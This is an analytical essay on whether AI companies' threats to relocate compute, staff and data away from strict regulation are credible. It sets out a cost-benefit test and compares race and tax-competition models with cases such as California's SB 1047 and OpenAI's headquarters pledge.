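# Are threats to relocate credible in AI competition? Moving compute, staff and data

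## What a relocation threat is and when to believe it

In a memorandum dated 27 October, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California and give 21 days' written notice before any move. OpenAI had argued for months that it was central to the state's economy. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*, this was a hint that jobs and capital would leave if the company did.

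A relocation threat is a warning that a company will move its work out of a place if the government there adopts or keeps a rule the company dislikes. AI companies give such warnings often, and most are vaguer than they first sound. Nobody at OpenAI publicly promised to leave California, for example. Loizos (2025), in *OpenAI denies that it’s weighing a ‘last-ditch’ California exit*, relayed both a Wall Street Journal report that executives were discussing a move and the company's answer that it had no plans to leave. Sam Altman, its chief executive, reportedly told the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that he would neither leave the state nor sue it if Bonta blocked the company's restructuring. It is hard to tell how much the hint of a move helped OpenAI. The memorandum's many promises on safety and governance may have been enough for Bonta on their own, though the promise about the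 headquarters is the first numbered term of the deal.

### Relocation, market withdrawal and diversion

Relocation means moving AI development out of a jurisdiction, whether by moving the headquarters, the staff, the computing hardware or the files that make up the models. A company that relocates can still sell to customers in the place it left. The home government is the government of the place the company leaves, and the host government is the government of its destination.

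Market withdrawal means that a company stops selling in a jurisdiction, whether or not it ever developed anything there. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between states and companies, give the example of Google leaving China over its censorship laws. Altman's 2023 remark about leaving the EU is best read as a threat of market withdrawal. He later took it back, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*.

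Diversion, which is easy to mistake for an exit, means building the next data centre or office elsewhere while keeping the existing ones. OpenAI shelved a planned UK data centre in April 2026 because of uncertainty over copyright law and high energy costs, but *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (Shehadi, 2026) also reported that the company was doubling its London staff from 200. The same month, Roland Busch, the head of the German engineering group Siemens, announced that most of the €1 billion it had set aside for industrial AI would go to the United States because of EU rules, according to cash.ch's *Regulierungs-«Unsinn»*. His threat concerned new investment, and he did not propose to close anything in Europe.

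Companies also tend to mix threats with forecasts. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. This was a prediction about what other people would do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case against AI rules, cites a broader warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development towards places with minimal oversight. Another forecast is displacement, in which foreign rivals under lighter rules pull ahead. This can happen even if nobody relocates, so evidence that a company would never move does not refute it.

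Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* lists chips, employees, money and intellectual property as what a company would have to move to get fully out of the American government's reach. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The staff who matter most are the researchers and engineers who know how to build the models, and the data are the text, code, images and user records that the models learn from. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, and the file, unlike a data centre, can be copied over a network.

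### A game with two steps

The simplest model of a relocation threat is a game in which the government decides whether to set a rule, and the company then decides whether to stay or leave.

A threat is credible if the party making it would still want to carry it out after the other side refused to give way. Suppose a company announces that it will leave if a rule passes, and the government passes the rule anyway. The company must now choose between living with the rule and paying to move, and it will stay if that leaves it better off. A government that can predict that the company will stay has no reason to give way.

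Game theorists call a set of plans subgame perfect when every player would still want to follow its plan at every point in the game, even those it hopes never to reach. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) applies this standard to a game in which a regulator first sets safety requirements and AI developers then decide how much to invest.

Real exchanges between companies and regulators have more steps. In Lancieri and colleagues' version, a company facing a new rule first chooses whether to comply or evade, the regulator then decides whether to step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion, and full withdrawal comes last. In the short game, "staying" should therefore mean the cheapest way of staying. If a company could partly comply at little risk, its threat to leave is weaker than its estimate of the cost of full compliance would suggest.

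### The test

Six quantities settle the company's choice in the second step:

- C is what the rule costs the company if it stays.
- a is the avoidable share, the part of C that the company would escape by moving, between 0 and 1.
- M is the cost of moving, including the value of lost time.
- S is what the host government pays the company to come.
- p is the chance that the home government blocks or punishes the move.
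- L is what the company loses if that happens, counting the saving it then fails to make.

Staying costs C. Going costs the part of the rule that follows the company, (1 − a)C, plus the move, less the host's payment, plus the expected penalty: (1 − a)C + M − S + pL. Going is cheaper, and the threat credible, when

aC > M − S + pL.

Suppose a rule would cost a company $100 million over the rule's lifetime, and the company could avoid 80% of that by moving. The move costs $50 million, the host offers $10 million, and there is a 10% chance that the home government responds in a way that costs the company $200 million. Moving would save $80 million at an expected cost of $60 million (50 − 10 + 20), so the company would go.

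Now suppose the rule applies to everyone who sells in the market, wherever they are based, so that moving avoids only 10% of its cost. The rule is as expensive as before, but the left side drops to 10 and the right side is unchanged, so the company stays. With these numbers, the threat is not credible whenever moving would avoid less than 60% of the cost.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, argued that leaving California would make no sense because the bill would still apply to companies that left. His reply to OpenAI is quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. A tax on data centres is nearly the opposite case, because a company can escape it by computing somewhere else, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that mobile firms may do so. Even when a company can escape a rule by moving, it avoids only the difference between its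 old obligations and those at its destination. China, often cited as an unregulated alternative, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before a model's release, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

The inequality also applies to the other two moves, with some relabelling. In a market withdrawal, a is close to 1 because few of a market's rules apply to a company that sells nothing there, and M is mostly the profit the company gives up. In a diversion, M is only the extra cost of building the next site abroad instead of at home, which may be small or negative. Diversion threats are therefore credible more often than threats to move something that already exists, though less is at stake in each one.

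Relocation threats can also have some effect. Busch's complaint was one of many, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, took up the industry's cause. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes the resulting deal of 7 May 2026. The European Parliament had wanted to take all regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, out of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The negotiators removed only machinery, one of twelve sectors, and postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, but they kept the core obligations.

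### What the test leaves out

The test treats a move as a single event, but a company can leave gradually. It can hire its next researchers abroad, then run its next training run there, and wait years to decide whether to move its headquarters. A LessWrong commenter on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argued that politicians would find a mass exodus easier to act on than a trickle of people to Mistral, a French AI developer. Redwood Research expects substantial backlash even against a gradual departure. Both may be right, depending on how long the departure goes unnoticed. Small steps lower p, but they may also lower a, because a rule tied to the headquarters, for example, applies until the headquarters moves.

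A company may also want to relocate for reasons other than money. Redwood's essay describes a scenario in which American companies want to leave because of democratic backsliding, or because the government has turned its powers on them, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. The value of independence could be added to C, but nobody outside the company could check the figure. A company with this motive also gains little from moving only part of its operations, because the US government keeps its leverage if the company still rents computers from American cloud providers.

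The largest gap is that the government does not know M, the cost of moving. Companies know roughly what a move would cost them, but they have good reason to understate it, and to overstate the cost of the rule.

### Why bluffs work

Suppose the example also includes a second company, for which moving would cost $150 million instead of $50 million. Its right side is 160 and its left side is 80, so it would not move. It can still issue the same press release as the first company, and the government cannot tell from the text whether the company that issued it would move.

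The government may still give way. Suppose the rule is worth 10 to the public if the company stays, and the public would lose 90 if it left. Keeping the rule is better only if the chance of departure is below one in ten. Above that, a government that goes by expected value drops the rule, even though nearly nine in ten companies making the threat may be bluffing. The more a government stands to lose, the less credible a threat has to be to make it yield. A government that always yields on these terms will receive more threats, so it has good reason to estimate M itself.

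There is decent evidence from climate policy that governments overpay to keep firms from relocating. The EU makes industrial plants hold permits for their carbon emissions, and it gives free permits to industries it considers likely to move abroad. For *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* (2013), Martin, Muûls and colleagues interviewed managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries about how they would respond to carbon pricing. In most industries the average expected cut in production or jobs was well below 10%, and in no industry would the average firm have closed and left Europe. These are managers' own accounts, but managers had more reason to exaggerate the danger than to play it down, so the low figures are easier to trust.

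Firms varied widely around these averages. Martin and colleagues argue that payments are most efficient when they go to firms whose decisions they would change, weighted by the damage each departure would do. These are often not the firms most likely to leave, since those may leave anyway. The same reasoning applies to any government bargaining with a company. The researchers estimate that the EU could have kept the risk of relocation the same with a fraction of the free permits. Narrowing one of the criteria for exemption would have brought in around €3 billion a year.

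### Why preparations count for more than statements

A company can threaten to leave whether or not it means it, so a government should look for actions that only a company prepared to leave would take. California's Proposition 40, a ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires, showed the difference between threats and actions unusually clearly, though it concerned people moving themselves, not their companies. Opponents warned for months that the rich would leave. Some had already gone. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the investor Peter Thiel were among seven billionaires who left before the cut-off date of 1 January 2026, according to a Stanford paper described in IBTimes UK's *California Voters Reject Prop 40 Billionaire Tax After Seven Moguls Fled*. By the paper's estimate, they took $540 billion out of the tax's reach, about 30% of the state's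 billionaire wealth.

The test explains the timing. A person worth $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, and moving house costs almost nothing by comparison. The avoidable share was 1 before the cut-off and 0 afterwards, because the tax fell on anyone who was resident on that date. Later threats to leave over this tax were therefore not very credible.

Even a costly action such as leaving the state needs checking. The economist Gabriel Zucman, who helped design the tax, argued that Brin and some others probably remained California tax residents on the cut-off date because they kept ties there. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who faced the same bill, said he would stay, as Fox LA's *California Prop. 40 fails* reported. It is also not obvious that the industry followed those who left. Supporters of the measure noted that the state had attracted more venture funding since the proposal appeared,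 according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*. Voters rejected the tax in November by 52.8% to 47.2%. Opponents spent $378 million and supporters raised $33.5 million, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026), so nobody can say what part the departures played in the result.

Preparation not only reveals M but also lowers it, because money already spent no longer counts in the decision. If the second company in the example has put $100 million of its $150 million into a campus abroad, only $50 million remains to be paid, and its empty threat has become a real one. Janeba (2000) built a model on this idea in *Tax Competition When Governments Lack Commitment*. Barton explains the model in *Government Collusion in Janeba's Model of Multijurisdictional Tax Competition*. A firm first builds capacity in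 two countries, the governments then set their taxes, and the firm finally chooses where to produce. If each site could serve the whole market alone, the governments undercut each other until the tax is zero. Half of the firm's capacity then stands idle, and the firm pays for it only to make its threat to switch believable. If each site could serve only three quarters of the market, the remaining quarter must come from the other country, so both governments can still expect some revenue.

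Few AI companies would need to build facilities that sit idle to prepare for a move, which makes their preparations harder to interpret. A data centre abroad may be the first stage of an exit, or the company may have chosen the site just for its electricity supply. The data centre is good evidence that the company intends to leave only if a company that meant to stay would have little reason to build it.

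Governments can also make such preparations worthless by acting together. Barton adds to the model an agreement in which both countries hold their taxes at the maximum and split the firm's output. A government that breaks the agreement takes the whole market for one period and then gets nothing, so each keeps to it as long as it values revenue in the next period at least half as much as revenue now. A firm that expects the agreement stops adding spare capacity. The result assumes two identical countries and a single firm, and Barton suggests it might apply in places like the euro area.

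## Check what the model of competition assumes about movement

In Janeba's model, how far governments undercut each other depends on how much output the firm can switch between them. Predictions about AI rules depend just as much on how easily companies can move, but the people making these predictions seldom say how easy they think moving is.

"Race to the bottom" has two meanings. In a race model, companies or states compete to be first and cut precautions to go faster. The competitors in these models nearly always stay where they are. In a model of competition for mobile capital, governments cut taxes or rules to attract investment, and they do so only because investment can move. Someone who warns that a strict rule will drive labs abroad and so make the race more dangerous is relying on both models, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

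### Races between competitors who stay put

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

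Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable anyone is. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone, when the two effects balance:

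se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities.

This model has no countries or governments, and nothing a team does can change its capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) says capability depends on talent, money and other resources. A relocating lab would have to take these with it or replace them, so a move would most naturally be modelled as a loss of capability, c. Resources change hands only when teams merge, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend because having fewer teams usually reduces the danger. A team that changes country doesn't alter the number of teams, n, although it might raise enmity, e, if its new host is on worse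 terms with everyone else. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that companies would leave, but it does support the claim that less careful teams could displace a more careful one, since taking more care than its rivals makes a team more likely to lose to them.

The computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors took a different approach in *To regulate or not* (2019). In their model, companies either follow safety procedures, which cost money, or skip them and work faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes the same race in more detail. In each round, the companies split the income from the AI market in proportion to their speed. If a company is caught skipping precautions, nobody adopts its products.

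The main result is easiest to see when the final prize is much larger than everything else, a case that Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, discuss. Let unsafe companies be k times as fast as safe ones, and let q be their chance of avoiding disaster. Count the prize per unit of time, so that a safe winner gets 1. Then:

- Two safe companies expect 1/2 each.
- A safe company facing an unsafe one gets nothing, and the unsafe one expects kq.
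- Two unsafe companies expect kq/2 each.

A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects 1/4 from being safe and 3kq/4 from being unsafe. It will prefer safety only if kq is below 1/3, but both companies would be better off safe whenever kq is below 1. If skipping precautions makes a company 50% faster, companies that copy whatever succeeds will end up skipping them unless the risk of disaster exceeds 78%. They would all do better with safety once the risk passed 33%. (Bova and colleagues print these inequalities the other way round, but that contradicts their own statement that high risks favour safety.)

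Companies in this race model have no location either. Customers impose the penalty for being found out, so a company could not escape it by moving. Bova and colleagues add a government, but they assume it is strong enough that no company can deploy an advanced system without a regulator's oversight. In the terms of the test, this sets the avoidable share at zero. They find that paying private regulators only for catching unsafe companies works less well than paying them unless they miss one. That finding would need rethinking if companies could deploy from a place where none of those regulators had authority.

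*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the problem. In its model, one user, one AI creator and one regulator meet at random. Complying with the rules costs the creator c, and a regulator that enforces them imposes a penalty of u on a creator that does not comply. If a share x of users adopt AI and a share z of regulators enforce the rules, the creator does better by complying when uxz > c. If the penalty is four times the cost of compliance and every user adopts AI, more than a quarter of regulators must enforce the rules for this to hold. In the basic version of the model, none do, because enforcement costs them money and brings them no benefit.

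This model does not include movement between regulatory blocs, and neither do the race models of 2026. A creator that could choose its regulator would presumably choose one that does not enforce. But in one of the paper's extensions, users turn down AI when its regulator has a bad reputation, so a creator that moved to a lax regulator would lose those customers, which might deter it from moving.

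### The race models of 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks). When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

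In this model, resources can be divided differently between firms, but they do not move between places. A company that took all its chips and staff abroad would leave total resources and the number of firms unchanged, so by the model's logic the risk would stay the same. The risk would rise if some staff stayed behind and founded a rival. When there are few firms, extra resources can make each one safer, according to UChicago Harris, because there is more to spend on safety as well as speed. In that case, a relocation that used up resources would make the company less safe.

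The article also points out that firms may sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry, because common limits relieve the pressure to cut corners. Such a firm would object mainly to a rule that bound it but not its rivals. Its complaint would be about displacement, even if phrased as a threat to leave.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits could happen at any time.

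The choice comes down to growth against survival. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety, and that both firms' profits grow at a rate d when both race. If they discount future profits at a rate r and face a constant disaster risk λ while ahead of safety, racing for ever is worth 1/(r − d + λ) times current profit. Keeping pace with safety is worth 1/(r − gd), because growth is slower but there is no risk. Both firms are better off pacing when

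λ > (1 − g)d.

If profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and safety advances at half of full speed, pacing is better for both firms once the yearly risk exceeds about 10%. They may still race above that level, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which racing and pacing are both equilibria, and a higher range in which racing is no longer an equilibrium.

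In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses loses only the profit growth it gives up, and capability never passes from one firm to the other. The firms have no location, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Relocation would act partly like an involuntary pause. It might also make a firm harder to watch. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for longer, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A move to a country with weak disclosure rules could therefore undermine pacing even if the safety rules there were just as strict.

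Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race. Three labs each divide their own compute between customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. The race runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs finish in 18 months. A common rule on how much compute goes to capability research would stretch this to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusts the strength of the contest so that the labs choose the assumed pace. The 69 months is a result, but its accuracy depends on those guesses.

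The rule in Gan's model works because it binds every lab. If one lab restrains itself alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. If labs could escape the rule by moving, it would bind only those that stayed and lose much of its benefit. Gan does not model such a move, but the equations give some idea of how much it could delay a lab. A lab that halves the share of its compute devoted to research arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this short because the lab's stock of compute keeps doubling every six months. Losing half its chips would have the same effect in the equations, as long as the remaining stock kept doubling on schedule. Even a badly botched move could therefore delay a lab by only four months, though that may be enough to lose the prize.

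Only knowledge moves freely in Gan's analysis, and only in part of it. If every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead and they would all slow to the coordinated pace. Easier movement therefore doesn't always make a race worse. The effect depends on whether what moves is a discovery everyone can use or a company escaping a common rule. Gan adds that, in practice, publication involves delays and also helps foreign rivals.

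### When the racers are states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the competitors as states, which brings it closer to the arguments governments have. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses. Both pause if they are both afraid enough of losing control of the technology, and both race if neither is. In between, a mutual pause sometimes needs trust, and sometimes the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

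The model's results depend heavily on the gap in capability between the states, a single number that combines computing power, research progress and GDP. The model assumes that neither state's choice changes this number. Anyone who finds relocation threats credible should object to this assumption, because if labs move from a leading state that pauses to a laggard that does not, the pause narrows the gap. The laggard then has more reason to race, and the leader has less reason to pause. The strength of this objection depends on how easily labs can leave, and a government determined enough to impose a moratorium might also stop them from leaving.

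Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about whether fear of catastrophe restrains anyone. In Tan's two-player race, a disaster harms both players equally no matter who causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting, so even an enormous potential disaster does not slow the race. The two papers differ mainly over what restraint achieves. Pausing lowers the risk in Roussel and colleagues' model, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. If a country's pause only sent its labs abroad, it would achieve little and Tan's model would fit better, but the case for a pause would be stronger if the labs had to stay.

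Mobility would also weaken one of Tan's remedies. Tan calculates that making developers liable for twice the damage a disaster does to one player would stop the premature deployment, but enforcing that liability requires a court that can reach the developer.

### Capital that moves freely

In models of competition for mobile capital, the whole result comes from movement, which race models leave out. The economists George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski published the standard version in 1986. In their model, many identical places share a fixed world stock of capital, which can move between them at no cost. Each government taxes the capital inside its borders to pay for public services and has no better tax available.

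Let k be the capital in one place, f(k) what that capital produces, and t the tax on each unit. Capital flows until it earns the same return after tax everywhere:

f′(k) − t = ρ,

where f′(k) is what the last unit of capital produces and ρ is the return available in the rest of the world. A small place cannot change ρ. If it raises its tax, the last unit of capital must produce more to make up for it. Each additional unit produces less than the one before, so this happens only when some capital leaves. The owners of capital lose nothing, because they still earn ρ. The whole burden falls on things that cannot leave, such as workers and land.

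The government therefore gets less from the tax than its residents pay. Suppose that raising the tax rate by 10% drives out 2% of the capital. Revenue rises by only about 8%, but residents bear a cost equal to 10% of the old revenue, so each extra euro raised costs them about €1.25. In general, each extra euro costs them 1/(1 − ε) euros, where ε is the percentage of capital that leaves when the tax rate rises by 1%. The government stops raising the tax while another euro of public services would still be worth almost €1.25 to its residents.

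If all the governments raised their taxes together, the capital would have nowhere to go and raising an extra euro would cost residents one euro. Every place would be better off. Acting alone, each government sets a lower tax than it would if the others matched it. The tax stays above zero, unlike in Janeba's harshest case, because the capital leaves a little at a time.

In the earlier test's terms, M and p are zero and a is 1, so a threat to leave is credible whenever the tax is even slightly higher than elsewhere. These assumptions fit diversion better than relocation, because an existing lab would have to pay to move. If moving a unit of capital costs the equivalent of m a year, a government can keep its tax up to m above the tax elsewhere without losing capital.

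A safety rule also differs from a tax in what the government loses when a company leaves. If the danger is local, as with a polluting factory, it leaves with the company. But in a race like Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster hurts everyone wherever it starts, so the home government would lose the industry and the power to regulate it while still facing the risk. A government that believes this has more to fear from a departure than a tax collector does, so even a doubtful threat to relocate may sway it.

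### Why a leading location can charge more

In a 2004 paper on tax harmonisation, Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman showed that free movement need not force taxes down when companies gain from being close together. Economists call this gain agglomeration. A company in a cluster has suppliers, customers and specialised staff nearby, and it loses that advantage if it moves away on its own. The government of the leading location can therefore tax part of the gain without losing the company.

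A simplified version of their argument runs as follows. Suppose that companies in the leading location earn Ω times as much before tax as they would elsewhere, as long as the other companies stay put. The leading location sets its tax rate t, the other government responds with its own rate t*, and the companies then choose where to be. They stay if

Ω(1 − t) ≥ 1 − t*.

Suppose also that the other government would rather do without the industry than attract it with a tax below 10%. The leading location can then set a tax rate of up to 1 − 0.9/Ω. If being in the cluster raises earnings by 20%, so that Ω is 1.2, the limit is 25%. At that rate no company leaves, and the other government has no reason to undercut it.

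In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, capital leaves gradually when a government sets its tax too high, so the government has time to lower it. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, no companies leave until the tax passes a limit. Their departure then makes the cluster less valuable to the remaining companies, and the whole industry can leave. A government that has tightened its rules several times without losing any companies knows that it is still below the limit, but it doesn't know how close it is.

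The same reasoning weakens a threat by a single company. A company that leaves alone gives up the advantage of being in the cluster, while a group that moved together to the same place could keep some of it. In the test, the lost advantage belongs in M. Unlike the cost of shipping hardware, this loss recurs every year after the move.

Baldwin and Krugman also found that closer economic ties between two places first widen the tax gap the leader can sustain and then narrow it. Companies spread out to be near their customers when trade is very costly, and their location hardly matters when trade is almost free. In the model, the leading location's advantage comes from proximity to markets and suppliers of goods, so it might already be small for AI services, which cross borders at almost no cost. But if AI labs cluster mainly to hire each other's researchers, the low cost of delivering the finished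 product is little guide to how much a lab would lose by leaving.

### A game in which AI companies can move

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, defines evasion as moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original country. This is relocation, though the company may move only a single activity.

Their game has a local version and a global one. In the local version, one government and the companies it regulates respond to each other's moves, and the government can answer evasion by extending its rules to conduct abroad. This version can end in no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal.

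Of these outcomes, only the mixture always requires movement to be cheap. The absence of regulation may also require it, if the government decides not to regulate because policing evasion would cost too much. When movement is expensive, companies are more likely to comply, but it can also make them more likely to withdraw, since a company that can neither tolerate a rule nor escape it by moving has no other option. So a government that learns that a company cannot afford to relocate should not conclude that its threat to withdraw is also empty.

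Lancieri and colleagues expect evasion to be expensive for companies that rely on large physical assets, which a government can seize, and much cheaper for digital services. Their best example of cheap evasion is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it successfully defended the scanning as fair use, and showed the results to readers in Europe. European copyright law did not apply to scanning done in the United States. Google did not have to move its headquarters or staff.

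The example also shows why assuming a single cost of movement can be misleading. An AI company might be able to train a model abroad cheaply even if moving the whole company would be ruinously expensive. Whether training abroad helps the company avoid a rule depends on the rule. The EU's AI Act can cover a provider anywhere if its system affects the EU market, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU.

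Governments can respond by removing the advantage of moving. In 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. Moving a server abroad costs the same as before, but it no longer puts the data beyond the reach of a warrant. Lancieri and colleagues note that evasion is fairly rare even among digital firms, partly because companies expect such responses.

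The global version of the game adds governments that compete for companies. A company can share its gains from evasion with a host country, which then has a reason to keep its rules light. Ireland attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation, gained well-paid jobs and exports, and had more reason to please the industry as the industry grew. Luxembourg and the Netherlands came under pressure to match it. This step depends on cheap relocation more than any other. If the move costs more than the company saves, there are no gains to share, and the host would have to pay for the move.

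Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results for the world as a whole:

- Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion.
- Countries harmonise their rules because the differences have become too costly.
- Companies adopt one large market's strict rules everywhere, as Apple did when it put USB-C ports on all its new iPhones after the EU required them. This is known as the Brussels effect.
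- Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and the market fragments.

None of these requires that companies can relocate cheaply. They depend mostly on how far governments disagree and how much companies lose by making a different product for each market. The Brussels effect depends on access to customers, and a company that moved its laboratories would still want to sell to those customers. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments care too much about leading in the technology to accept each other's rules.

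Lancieri and colleagues also warn that companies may play governments off against each other until AI rules are very weak. Their main American example is the veto of California's SB 1047, which they attribute to pressure based on the innovation race. That pressure is closer to displacement than to relocation. In an article on the same work, they suggest that the American government's turn against AI regulation in January 2025 may invite companies to move operations to the United States. This would strengthen threats against the EU, but it would do little for an American company that wanted to threaten Washington, since the company is already in the United States.

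The game has no numerical payoffs, and Lancieri and colleagues themselves call the local version naïve. Readers can use it to identify which considerations push a company towards evasion, but not to predict whether a particular company would leave. It also doesn't model a race, in the sense of a choice between speed and safety. The table compares it with the other models.

| Model | What can move | Cost of moving | Prediction |
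|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nothing, though teams can merge | Not modelled | More teams and more enmity usually mean less safety |
| *To regulate or not* | Nothing | Not modelled | Companies may skip safety even when all would gain from it |
| Alalawi and colleagues | Nothing | Not modelled | Regulators do not enforce rules unless they gain by it |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Nothing between places | Not modelled | Splitting the same resources among more firms raises risk |
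| Fudenberg and Koh | Nothing | Not modelled | Firms race when risk is low and can pace themselves when it is high |
| Gan | Published findings | None | A rule binding every lab slows the race from 18 months to 69 |
| Roussel and colleagues | Nothing | Not modelled | States pause if they fear losing control enough |
| Tan | Nothing | Not modelled | Players deploy too early however large the shared disaster |
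| Zodrow and Mieszkowski | All capital | None | Taxes settle below the level each government wants |
| Baldwin and Krugman | Companies | Loss of the cluster's advantages | The leading place can charge more, up to a limit |
| Lancieri and colleagues | Companies' activities | Low for digital services, high for physical assets | Fragmented rules with bursts of cooperation |

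## Establish what would move and which rules the move would escape

Companies that warn about leaving seldom say what they would move. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. OpenAI is already a Delaware corporation, so incorporating elsewhere, which is only paperwork, would have changed nothing for it. If it had stopped releasing models in California, it would have been withdrawing from a market rather than relocating, and would have lost its customers in the most populous American state.

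How much of a rule's burden a company could avoid by relocating depends on whether it is considering moving compute, staff or data. It also depends on what brings the company under the rule, which is often easier to find out because the law's text usually states it.

### What brings a company under a rule

A law can regulate one activity but apply to a company because of another. SB 1047 regulated development by requiring companies to carry out safety evaluations of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut down any such model still in their possession. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator argued that companies outside California would be free of this burden, which would create a huge incentive to take innovation out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Wiener (2024), replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the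 bill would still apply to companies that left, because it covered any developer doing business in California, as the state's privacy law does.

Wiener had an obvious interest in reading the bill this way, and no court tested his reading because the governor vetoed the bill. Companies might also have argued that the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate work done in another. But Y Combinator's argument depended on the bill applying only to companies based in California, and Wiener, the bill's sponsor, plainly did not intend that.

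Many laws combine several rules that apply for different reasons. To find the avoidable share, divide the total cost into parts. Let w be a part's share of the cost. Let m be 1 if the move takes the company out of that part's reach and 0 if it doesn't. Let h be the fraction of that part's cost that the host government's own rules would impose anyway. Then

a = the sum of w × m × (1 − h) over all the parts.

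Suppose 20% of a law's cost falls on data centres in the country, 30% on research done there and 50% on sales to its residents. A company plans to move its data centres and researchers abroad and keep selling to those residents. The destination country has no rules on data centres, but its research rules would cost the company 40% as much as the old ones. Moving would therefore avoid all of the data-centre cost and 60% of the research cost, which is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 38% of the total. In the earlier example of a $100 million rule, moving paid only if it avoided at least 60% of the cost, so this company would stay.

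A rule can also cover more on paper than regulators can enforce in practice. TechTrenches, a blog critical of EU regulation, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that Italy banned in January 2025 after it denied that EU privacy law applied to it. Italians can still reach the service through a virtual private network, and DeepSeek has no European subsidiary for regulators to fine. An American or European company could get into the same position only by closing its European offices and giving up most of its business customers there, which goes well beyond relocating.

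### Taxes on servers and taxes on sales

How much of a tax a company can avoid by moving depends on what triggers the tax, so the same company may be able to avoid most of one tax and little of another. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as Britain that gets its AI from a foreign company. The company charges British users well above its costs and takes the difference out of the country as a licence fee, worth about 13% of national output. Ordinary corporation tax collects almost none of this because the fee is a deductible expense.

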